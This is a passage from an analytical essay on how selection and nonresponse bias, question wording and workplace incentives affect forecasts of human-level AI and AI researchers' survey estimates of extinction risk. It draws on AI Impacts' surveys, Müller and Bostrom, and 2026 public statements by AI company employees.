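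But AGI researchers might also expect human-level AI sooner because they know more about it. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considers this explanation along with selection for optimism and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. She tried to distinguish the three by the pattern of forecast dates. Under the planning fallacy, AGI researchers' forecasts might all be a fixed fraction of other researchers' forecasts, such as half as many years away. If AGI researchers were selected for optimism, their forecasts should look like the early part of the other researchers' range. If they were better informed, their forecasts might form a narrower band, or avoid dates that insiders knew to be wrong. All three patterns roughly fitted the data.

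AI Impacts therefore treated the gap between the groups as a likely upper limit on the effect of selection. A better test would be to ask students, before they choose a speciality and again some years later, when they expect human-level AI. A gap at the start would point to selection, while one that appeared later would point to expertise or the planning fallacy.

### Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts

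An earlier analysis of the same collection seemed to show that expertise made no difference. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared 62 predictions they classed as expert with 33 they classed as non-expert. About a third of each group (21 expert and 13 non-expert predictions) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One popular explanation for this cluster is that predicting AI in about 20 years makes a forecaster's work seem relevant, with little risk of being proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and from 15 earlier predictions that had already failed.

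In 2016 Katja Grace noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had apparently used a column for how each person reached their prediction instead, so experts who relied on intuition were in one group and experts who gave an argument were in the other. Kurzweil and Brooks were in both, because each had made several predictions. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

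Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the speaker's field. Of the AGI researchers' predictions, 54% were 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers, the shares were 27% and 23%, and for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, they were 13% and 50%. These percentages come from small numbers of predictions, but they no longer suggest that experts and outsiders think alike. They don't show that experts are right, either, since selection would produce the same pattern.

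A follow-up, *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, compared people who had volunteered predictions with experts who had been polled. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie had asked people working in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Of the 63 answers, 26 were for more than 50 years and only one was for ten years or less. These predictions looked much later than the volunteered ones. AI Impacts objected that most of the volunteered predictions were made decades after the poll, so the comparison was weak evidence of how surveys differ from statements. It added that the few statements made very early were unusually optimistic, so a comparison within the same period would have shown an even larger gap.

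### The experts who did not answer Müller and Bostrom

Müller and Bostrom expected some sceptics to ignore their survey. Their letter to the most-cited AI authors asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences whose participants they invited, refused and called the questionnaire a waste of time. The survey was short and entirely about human-level AI, and the letter mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, so AI Impacts' argument that people decide whether to take part before they see the questions doesn't hold for a survey like this one.

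Some sceptics did answer. Almost 18% of respondents ticked a box indicating that no method would ever contribute to building such a machine.

Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply to their survey. Of these, 11 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 17 were among the 100 most-cited authors. One conference attendee replied, giving a date for a 50% chance of human-level AI that was 55 years later than that group's median. Two of the most-cited authors replied, with dates averaging 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom saw no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

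These three replies are weak evidence about whether non-respondents expected later dates. If half of all non-respondents expected a later date than their group's median, three replies chosen at random would include exactly one late date 38% of the time. If 70% did, this would happen 19% of the time. The result is therefore only twice as likely with no bias as with a large bias. The evidence is even weaker than this ratio suggests, because the three who eventually replied were not a random sample of non-respondents.

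The distortion is clearer in the four groups' response rates. People who attended conferences on AGI made up 20% of those invited but 42% of respondents, because 65% of them replied, compared with 22% of everyone else, a selection ratio of 2.9. The overall median date for a 50% chance was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. But acquaintance, rather than their expectations, could explain much of the AGI group's higher response rate, because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted their conferences and announced the survey there.

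Müller and Bostrom's averages also exclude some respondents who expected slow progress. Respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year, and the averages omit those answers. Only seven people ticked it for a 50% chance, but 28 of the 170 ticked it for a 90% chance. The published median for a 90% chance, 2075, covers only those who named a year. If the 28 were counted as later than any named year, the median would fall about 60% of the way through the named years instead of halfway, so it would probably be later than 2075.

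### Whether money and status favour short timelines

Jessica Taylor argued in 2019 that incentives in AI favour forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon. Funders have more reason to support a project that might succeed soon. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave it €1.3 billion. Fear of a rival can also attract funding. When Japan launched an ambitious AI programme in 1982, American companies and the Defense Department responded with projects of their own. Some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the Japanese threat to win government money.

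Taylor also thought the field punished its critics. Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked AI research in 1965, MIT colleagues who worked on AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". More recently, prominent researchers had told the psychologist Gary Marcus to stop criticising current methods unless he had an alternative. Taylor objected that under such a rule, only people who think they know how to build human-level AI could criticise a proposed way of doing so. She thought researchers were mostly deceiving themselves rather than lying, and she described her evidence as suggestive rather than conclusive.

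Her critics replied that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about incentives to predict a late arrival. AI researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding feared hype, and long timelines sounded more scientific. A researcher could also attract funding by saying that human-level AI was far off but that today's methods would transform industry, without making a promise that might embarrass them. Several of the field's most famous scientists had publicly said that human-level AI was nowhere near. Some of the criticism of Marcus was also about whether he was claiming credit for other people's ideas. LeCun, one of his critics, himself said truly intelligent machines were very far away.

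The examples of Dreyfus and Marcus are a serious problem for the claim that the field silences slow-progress forecasters. Dreyfus suffered socially for his criticism, but he went on publishing for decades. Marcus, also a sceptic, later tried to get a forecast on the record by publicly offering to bet Elon Musk that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Supporters raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk did not respond (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022).

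Another point raised in the argument was that people with short timelines may have a reason to stay quiet. Someone who thinks two existing techniques could be combined to produce human-level AI might not want to say so, in case somebody tries it. Taylor reported that a respected figure in AI safety had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments because doing so might speed up progress. She and her critics agreed that such secrecy harmed public debate, but disagreed about whether it was justified. It would hide forecasters who expect fast progress, or at least their reasons, and so skew published forecasts toward later dates.

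Neither side measured the net effect of these pressures. One critic suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would have been more informative than listing more incentives.

### What has happened since

Public forecasts now put human-level AI much sooner than they used to. A decade ago, people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in as little as 20 years, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. Now even people who are fairly sceptical of the risks often expect it in five or ten years. Helen Toner likewise argues, in the first post on her Substack, that even "long" timelines have become short. Survey forecasts moved more slowly. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061 in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and 2059 in its 2022 successor,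 according to *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022).

AI has also passed many milestones earlier than experts predicted in surveys. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a median date of 2026 for AI that could write a good high-school essay, and ChatGPT was writing them by the end of 2022. At the 2009 conference on AGI, 21 attendees gave a median of 2040 for a machine passing the Turing test. Rao (2026) reports in *AI has passed the Turing test* that two language models have now passed one. The attendees' forecast was too late even though they came from the group that AI Impacts suspected of expecting AI too soon. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet uses its own version of the test, and forecasters on Metaculus have put the chance of a machine passing it before 2030 at 85%, on a question opened by Barnett (2020).

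*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks what the site calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was correct. Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was among those that were wrong. These five are a poor sample of all public predictions, because they were picked for being loud and because forecasts with early deadlines are the first that can be marked wrong. Still, they show that the most prominent forecasts could be too early even though typical survey answers were too late.

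A biased sample of forecasts, meaning one whose median differs from the median of all experts, can still be more accurate than an unbiased one. If experts as a whole expect human-level AI too late, leaving out those who expect slow progress moves the median toward the correct date. In AI Impacts' data, the median prediction was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. If human-level AI arrives before 2042, the midpoint of those dates, the AGI researchers' median will have been closer, even if they were only more optimistic and knew nothing the others didn't. An early arrival would therefore not prove that they had better information, or that the published predictions fairly represented expert opinion.

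The same bias made earlier forecasts worse. All six predictions in the collection from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, and all six were wrong. Michie's poll was a better guide, since nearly three-quarters of its experts chose 50 years or more.

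## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI and the researchers who did not answer

Collections of public predictions leave out everyone who never volunteered one. AI Impacts has tried to fill this gap by writing to thousands of AI researchers. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions each time. Its best-known result is that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. But more than four-fifths of the people invited in 2023 didn't reply, and critics suspect that those who did were more worried than the rest.

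### How the 2023 survey worked

The organisers began with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues for AI research (five conferences and a journal). According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the other 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The organisers invited people based on their publication record, so they couldn't pick experts whose views they liked.

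The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Recipients got an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. They could earn $50, or have it donated to charity, for completing a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes.

Payment can reduce participation bias because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the organisers offered money to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers decided to pay everyone, including the unpaid group.

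The pilot could also have tested for bias. If researchers who answer only when paid hold the same views as those who answer for free, opinion probably has little to do with who replies. But the organisers designed the pilot to compare response rates, and they later offered payment to the unpaid group, which would make the two groups' opinions harder to compare.

Each respondent received two questions about catastrophe. One asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) will exist, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The other had three versions, assigned at random.

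| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
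| Chance that AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The other answers don't look like those of a group of campaigners. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Slightly more respondents wanted AI progress to speed up (38%) than to slow down (35%). And 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

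### What the critics objected to

In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risk and may therefore not have opened the survey. Their answers, the reader argued, would have differed from those of the people who responded. The reader also questioned the cost, which would be about $139,000 at $50 for each of the 2,778 respondents, and suggested inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and offering them more, such as $100 each.

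This proposal is sensible if the higher payment raises the response rate, but Grace replied that she had already tried $100 and that if anything it had lowered the rate. If 35% of the 4,000 did reply, the cost would be almost the same, and with 1,400 answers the margin of error from random sampling would grow only from about 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points. The share of invited people whose views remained unknown would fall from 85% to 65%.

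Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that framing the survey question in terms of extinction promotes the idea. The article also linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, support work on that threat. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that money for such surveys had been easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

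### Researchers who started the survey and stopped

Few people who started the 2023 survey quit partway through, as sceptics might have done if the questions about extinction irritated them. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered the most-skipped one, about when AI could replace AI researchers.

AI Impacts calculated how much the missing answers could matter. The missing people were the 5% who left early and the 5% of the remainder who skipped the extinction question. If they were all the least concerned, the medians would still be 5%. If they were all the most concerned, the median for the general extinction question would rise to 10%, because 47% of those who answered it already gave at least that much. In either case, the share giving at least 10% would change by only about five points.

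The 2022 survey is weaker on this point, since only 73% of its respondents finished. The share who put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Researchers may have become less worried, but some of the drop could also be due to unconcerned people abandoning the 2022 survey.

Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey but left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. AI Impacts argues that if the subject put many people off, more of those who started answering would have quit when they reached it. Including the 492 would change the share of people who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more from 38% to somewhere between 32%, if none of them held that view, and 47%, if all of them did.

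The median is less secure. On the same question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If all 492 had answered and given less than 5%, that share would have fallen to 49% and the median to just below 5%. This is very unlikely, but it shows that a small change in the sample could alter the best-known figure.

### Researchers who never opened it

Most of the people who did not respond never saw a question. The vague invitation was the main protection against bias among them, since people can't easily avoid a subject they haven't been told about. Answers can be very different when people do know the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same extinction question to people who had chosen to attend an event on that subject at Harvard, and their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. The audience also differed from AI researchers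 in other ways and answered more than two years later, so the whole gap between their answers and the researchers' can't be attributed to self-selection.

The invitation did contain some clues, as it named some of the organisers, gave their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds. In 2022 Grace had tried different combinations of logos, including those of AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and response rates stayed at 8 to 9% before reminders. This suggests that the logos had little effect on how many people answered. They may still have affected which kinds of people answered, because a logo that attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics would leave the response rate unchanged.

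The invitation's phrase "the future of AI progress" is also less neutral about timelines than about risk. A forecaster who expects slow progress and finds the whole subject silly, as Dreyfus did, can tell from the invitation that the survey isn't for him. The organisers did keep the answers of sceptics who took part, entering "never" as 100 million years, whereas Müller and Bostrom had left such answers out of their averages.

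The organisers compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely.

Correcting for these gaps would change the results little. Industry and academic respondents both gave a median 5% chance of extinction. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the field. Highly cited authors were about as worried as everyone else. Respondents educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the others did, but weighting them by their share of the field would move the average date by only about a year. Their median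 for extinction was 10%, so their lower response rate made the field look slightly less worried than it was, not more worried as the critics suspected.

Like the demographic check in the 2016 survey, this check rules out a large bias from the traits it measured. Within each group, however, the researchers who answered could still hold different views from those who did not.

AI Impacts' strongest evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought only a little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Among those who had thought about these effects a lot or a great deal, the median was 9%. Someone who has hardly considered a danger is unlikely to take a fifteen-minute survey to warn people about it, so campaigners can't be the reason the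 overall median is as high as 5%.

A second calculation supports this. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal", which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Even if all of them had given at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, 31% of the remaining respondents would have done so too.

Neither result is evidence about how many worried researchers stayed away. If half of the most worried researchers had ignored the invitation, the median among people who had hardly thought about the subject would still be 5%, and the figures for the whole sample would be too low. The result also doesn't rule out a shortage of confident sceptics, who have usually thought about the subject a lot. Some people who couldn't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines may have had no forecast until they took the survey.

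In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 did. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions. One objected to advocacy for slowing AI down, and the other thought that attention to long-term risks was distracting from systemic problems. Grace thought it unlikely that people who declined for such reasons made up even a tenth of non-respondents. If they did, and none of them would have given a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the share giving that chance would fall from 38% to about 35%.

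Nobody used the link to report being too frightened to answer, but a frightened person might not have used it. The organisers promised to anonymise the results, but each invitee had a private link, and the organisers needed some way to send the $50 to anyone who wanted it. A cautious employee might have worried about being identified and preferred a method such as indirect questioning, which hides individual answers even from the people running the survey. None of AI Impacts' tests would detect someone who took part but gave an answer slightly different from what they believed.

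### How far the true figure could be from 38%

The economist Charles Manski is known for asking what data can show without any assumption about the missing answers, which in this survey is very little. Of the people the survey reached, 15% responded, and 38% of those respondents, or about 6% of everyone reached, gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The true share could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the other 85% agreed with them, to about 91%, if all of them did.

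The selection ratio lets us consider cases more plausible than either extreme. Here, a "worried" researcher is one who gives at least 10%. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as others, each worried respondent would represent half as many people in the field as an unworried one. Of every 100 respondents, 38 were worried. They would count as 19, against 62 for the rest, so the true share of worried researchers would be 19 ÷ (19 + 62), or 23%.

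| Selection ratio | Response rate of the worried | Response rate of everyone else | True share who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 21% | 55% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 38% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| 2.9 | 33% | 11% | 17% |
| 5.5 | 57% | 10% | 10% |

The ratio of 2.9 comes from Müller and Bostrom's survey, where it applied to attendees of conferences on general AI, many of whom knew the organisers. If worried researchers were that much more likely to answer than the others, one researcher in six would still be worried. The share would fall to one in ten only if more than half of all worried researchers had answered and only a tenth of the others had. A gap that large is hard to believe when the invitation was vague and everyone was offered $50.

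Much less response bias would overturn the claim that the median is at least 5%. Since 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, the true share would fall below half if such people were 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest. A few campaigners couldn't cause that, but a mild tendency across the whole field could, for example if people who think AI may be dangerous were slightly more willing to spend time on a survey about its future. Grace's survey is therefore much better evidence that a substantial minority of researchers are worried than it is of exactly where the median lies.

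The direction of the bias also affects how divided the field appears. If the true share were 23%, more than three-quarters of researchers would put the risk below 10%, while at 55% they would be split almost evenly.

### Surveys that found less concern

O'Donovan and colleagues published a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025, with more than 4,000 respondents. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This seems to contradict Grace's results.

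O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate, so they must have contacted roughly 100,000 people. AI Impacts also points out that they chose their population in a way outsiders can't check, apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and seem not to have reported any attempt to measure nonresponse bias. Grace is defending her own survey against a rival, but at least the first two complaints concern choices that could change the results.

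Who chose to respond probably doesn't explain the gap between 3% and 38%. If both questions measured the same opinion and O'Donovan and colleagues' sample were perfectly representative, worried researchers would have to have been about 20 times as likely as others to answer Grace's survey. It is much more likely that the questions measured different things. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something that is already happening.

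Grace's respondents rated how much concern 11 possible scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh.

A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues gives the critics better support. Zhang's team wrote to 2,652 authors from two of the same conferences, and 524 took part, a response rate of 20%. The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in Grace's 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The questions were very similar, so wording is a less convincing explanation for the difference. The lower median could reflect a different mix of respondents, differences in the rest of the questionnaire, or a real dip in concern between 2016 and 2022.

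### How much the wording matters

Organisers can measure the effect of question wording much more reliably than the effect of non-response. They give different versions of a question to random halves of the same sample, so any large difference in the answers must come from the wording.

The effect on dates was large. Respondents who estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. For those who estimated the same for every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

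The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers implied 34 years. By comparison, correcting for the low response rate of people educated in Asia would move the date by about a year.

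Wording had a smaller effect on the risk estimates, but it made some of them inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from any AI cause, yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while the group asked about any AI cause gave 5%. Naming a particular cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. Respondents also gave a lower average, 9%, when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they considered extinction by itself.

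Across the four questions, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%. For participation bias to distort the result as much as the choice among these reasonable questions did, worried researchers would have to be 1.7 times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else.

Other formats can change the answers even more. Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower when they were shown the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". A change that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Grace doubts that AI researchers would react the same way. She notes that this is a single result, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. Respondents who had thought more about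 the subject had presumably met other examples of unlikely events, yet they gave slightly higher estimates instead of much lower ones.

Respondents may also give different answers when they have to choose a single outcome instead of stating probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 9.7% of the 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term effect on humanity. Someone who sees a 20% chance of disaster would not choose that answer but would count among the worried in Grace's survey.

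Grace accepts that her wording leaves an important ambiguity. The extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some respondents wrote about dangers other than extinction. A newspaper that reports the results as the chance that AI kills everyone may therefore be reporting a prediction the respondents did not make.

### The 2024 round and its higher median

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms that number. AI Impacts describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey was larger.

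The median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment on the general question was 10%, double the 2023 figure. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, reports the same median, based on 1,489 answers to a question about extinction. But the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so opinion changed much less than the doubled median suggests.

The median of all answers to the three extinction questions doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 after only a small shift in responses, because people tend to give round numbers. In 2023, about 47% of the answers were 10% or higher, so the median was below 10%. In 2024 the share was 51%, which raised the median to 10%.

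A change in who answered could explain a shift that small. If opinion made no difference to participation in 2023, but worried researchers were 1.2 times as likely as others to reply in 2024, that difference alone would produce the whole increase. The lower response rate made a larger bias of this kind possible, and it widened the worst-case bounds on the share giving at least 10% to 5% and 95%.

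The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042, and the forecast for automating every occupation moved from 2116 to 2098. There was still an unexplained gap of 56 years between the two forecasts.

These results did not appear until September 2026, 21 months after the survey. In July 2025 Grace told a reader who asked about them in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that they should be out soon, and her FAQ still listed them as coming soon that October. AI Impacts' announcement doesn't give a reason for the delay. Organisations, like individuals, can disclose forecasts selectively, but AI Impacts probably wasn't hiding an unwelcome result, since an organisation with links to the AI safety community had little reason to withhold a higher estimate of the risk. The delay meant that the newest figures were already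 old when they came out, which matters because the forecast had moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

According to Portfolio, the organisers think the 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues used to build the invitation list. Researchers who don't publish there are never invited, so larger payments and more reminders can't bring them into the sample. The worst-case bounds apply only to people on the list, so they don't cover these researchers either. In 2023 industry respondents had the same median as academics, but "industry" includes many companies that are far from building the most advanced systems, and their employees' answers are a poor guide to what people at the leading companies privately expect.

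## What employees of AI companies say in public and in private

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work with AI models months before the public sees them, so their private forecasts would be especially informative. But they also have unusual reasons not to publish those forecasts. An employee might hide her fears to protect her job. She might also exaggerate them, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. In September 2026 several employees said publicly that AI might cause human extinction, and journalists obtained private messages and anonymous interviews from many more.

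### What speaking out can cost

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI forbade former employees to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Those who refused to sign the agreement could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. Former employees could freely call OpenAI careful but could lose a lot of money for calling it reckless, which encourages selective disclosure whatever most employees believe. OpenAI dropped the terms later that month and released former employees from them, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

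The change did little for people who still worked there. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to retaliate against employees who criticized them and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while five of the seven who had left gave theirs.

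Some employees feared losing influence if they spoke publicly. In 2024 TIME described a report that the US State Department had commissioned from the company Gladstone AI, which spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Many of those who shared worries in private thought that going public would probably end their ability to affect important decisions. This fear deters people who care about the outcome more than people who don't, so the most conscientious pessimists may be the least likely to speak publicly. But Gladstone's chief executive described the project as a clearing house for researchers' concerns, so employees without concerns had little reason to use it.

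It is harder to tell how owning shares affects what employees say. Nearly all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Employees with shares have a reason to withhold a warning if they think it would frighten investors, or to exaggerate it if they think it would impress them.

### Laws that make some warnings safer

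California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has been in force since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, much as the signatories of the 2024 letter had asked.

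These rules protect employees who report certain dangers to specified recipients. They probably don't cover an employee who writes on social media that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, because the public isn't one of those recipients and her forecast may not concern anything her employer has done.

Congress could still override state laws on AI. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in 2026 that would override some of them, but Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it would let states keep their whistleblower laws. His statement appears in a critical post by thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

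A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves one out, so staying silent about a risk can be more dangerous for the company than disclosing it. Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. The listing doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks such a disaster is, because a careful lawyer would include a risk of one in a thousand as readily as a risk of one in five. The International Monetary Fund's long lists of warnings have the same weakness, since they don't give probabilities either.

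The disclosure may still help employees, because Anthropic would find it awkward to punish someone for repeating what it had told investors. But it can't be why they spoke up in September, since Anthropic didn't publish the filing until 26 October.

A company can also present one fact differently to two audiences. In the filing, Anthropic said it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve security, and warned investors that safety measures could cost it revenue. After its shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that announced a delay of at least six weeks and urged the whole industry to slow down. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, treats these as the same delay, described first as a business risk and then as leadership on safety.

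### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also in effect accused many executives and senior researchers of shading their forecasts to sound reassuring, writing that they chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but that he heard them express fear in private. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"* quotes the passage at length.

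Other researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings, but this time two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI do what its developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

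Hubinger's forecast of at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster within ten years was well above the typical survey answer. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance at 5% within 100 years.

But some senior people had already given alarming numbers in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" the year before, and that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, had put the risk as high as 20%. If these two were understating the risk, their public estimates were still high. Coxon's complaint was mainly about tone. Without the names of the people he meant, nobody can compare what they told him with what they told reporters.

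Some apparent gaps between public and private views also come from comparing answers to different questions. In August Anthropic had published an assessment that rated the risk from its models as low. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Hubinger, despite his 10% estimate, also described the risk from current models as low. He was worried about later systems that might emerge once AI could improve itself.

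Coxon and Marks also made claims about what their colleagues think, which people often misjudge. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, so evidently not everyone shared the fear he attributed to "the people building AI". Marks said senior employees were more concerned, but employees who spoke anonymously to Axios two months later thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Both could be right if the most senior researchers worry more than the executives do. An anonymous poll that recorded seniority could settle the question.

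### How one person's warning can release many others

After Coxon's post, an Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. The New York Times reported these messages in an article that also appeared in The Straits Times as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. Connor Leahy, who works for a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that people had been scared of seeming too alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break".

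In his work on the East European revolutions of 1989, Timur Kuran explains how people who have hidden their opinions can suddenly start voicing them. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before she will. It depends on how much it bothers her to hide her opinion and on the penalty for voicing it, which falls as more people speak.

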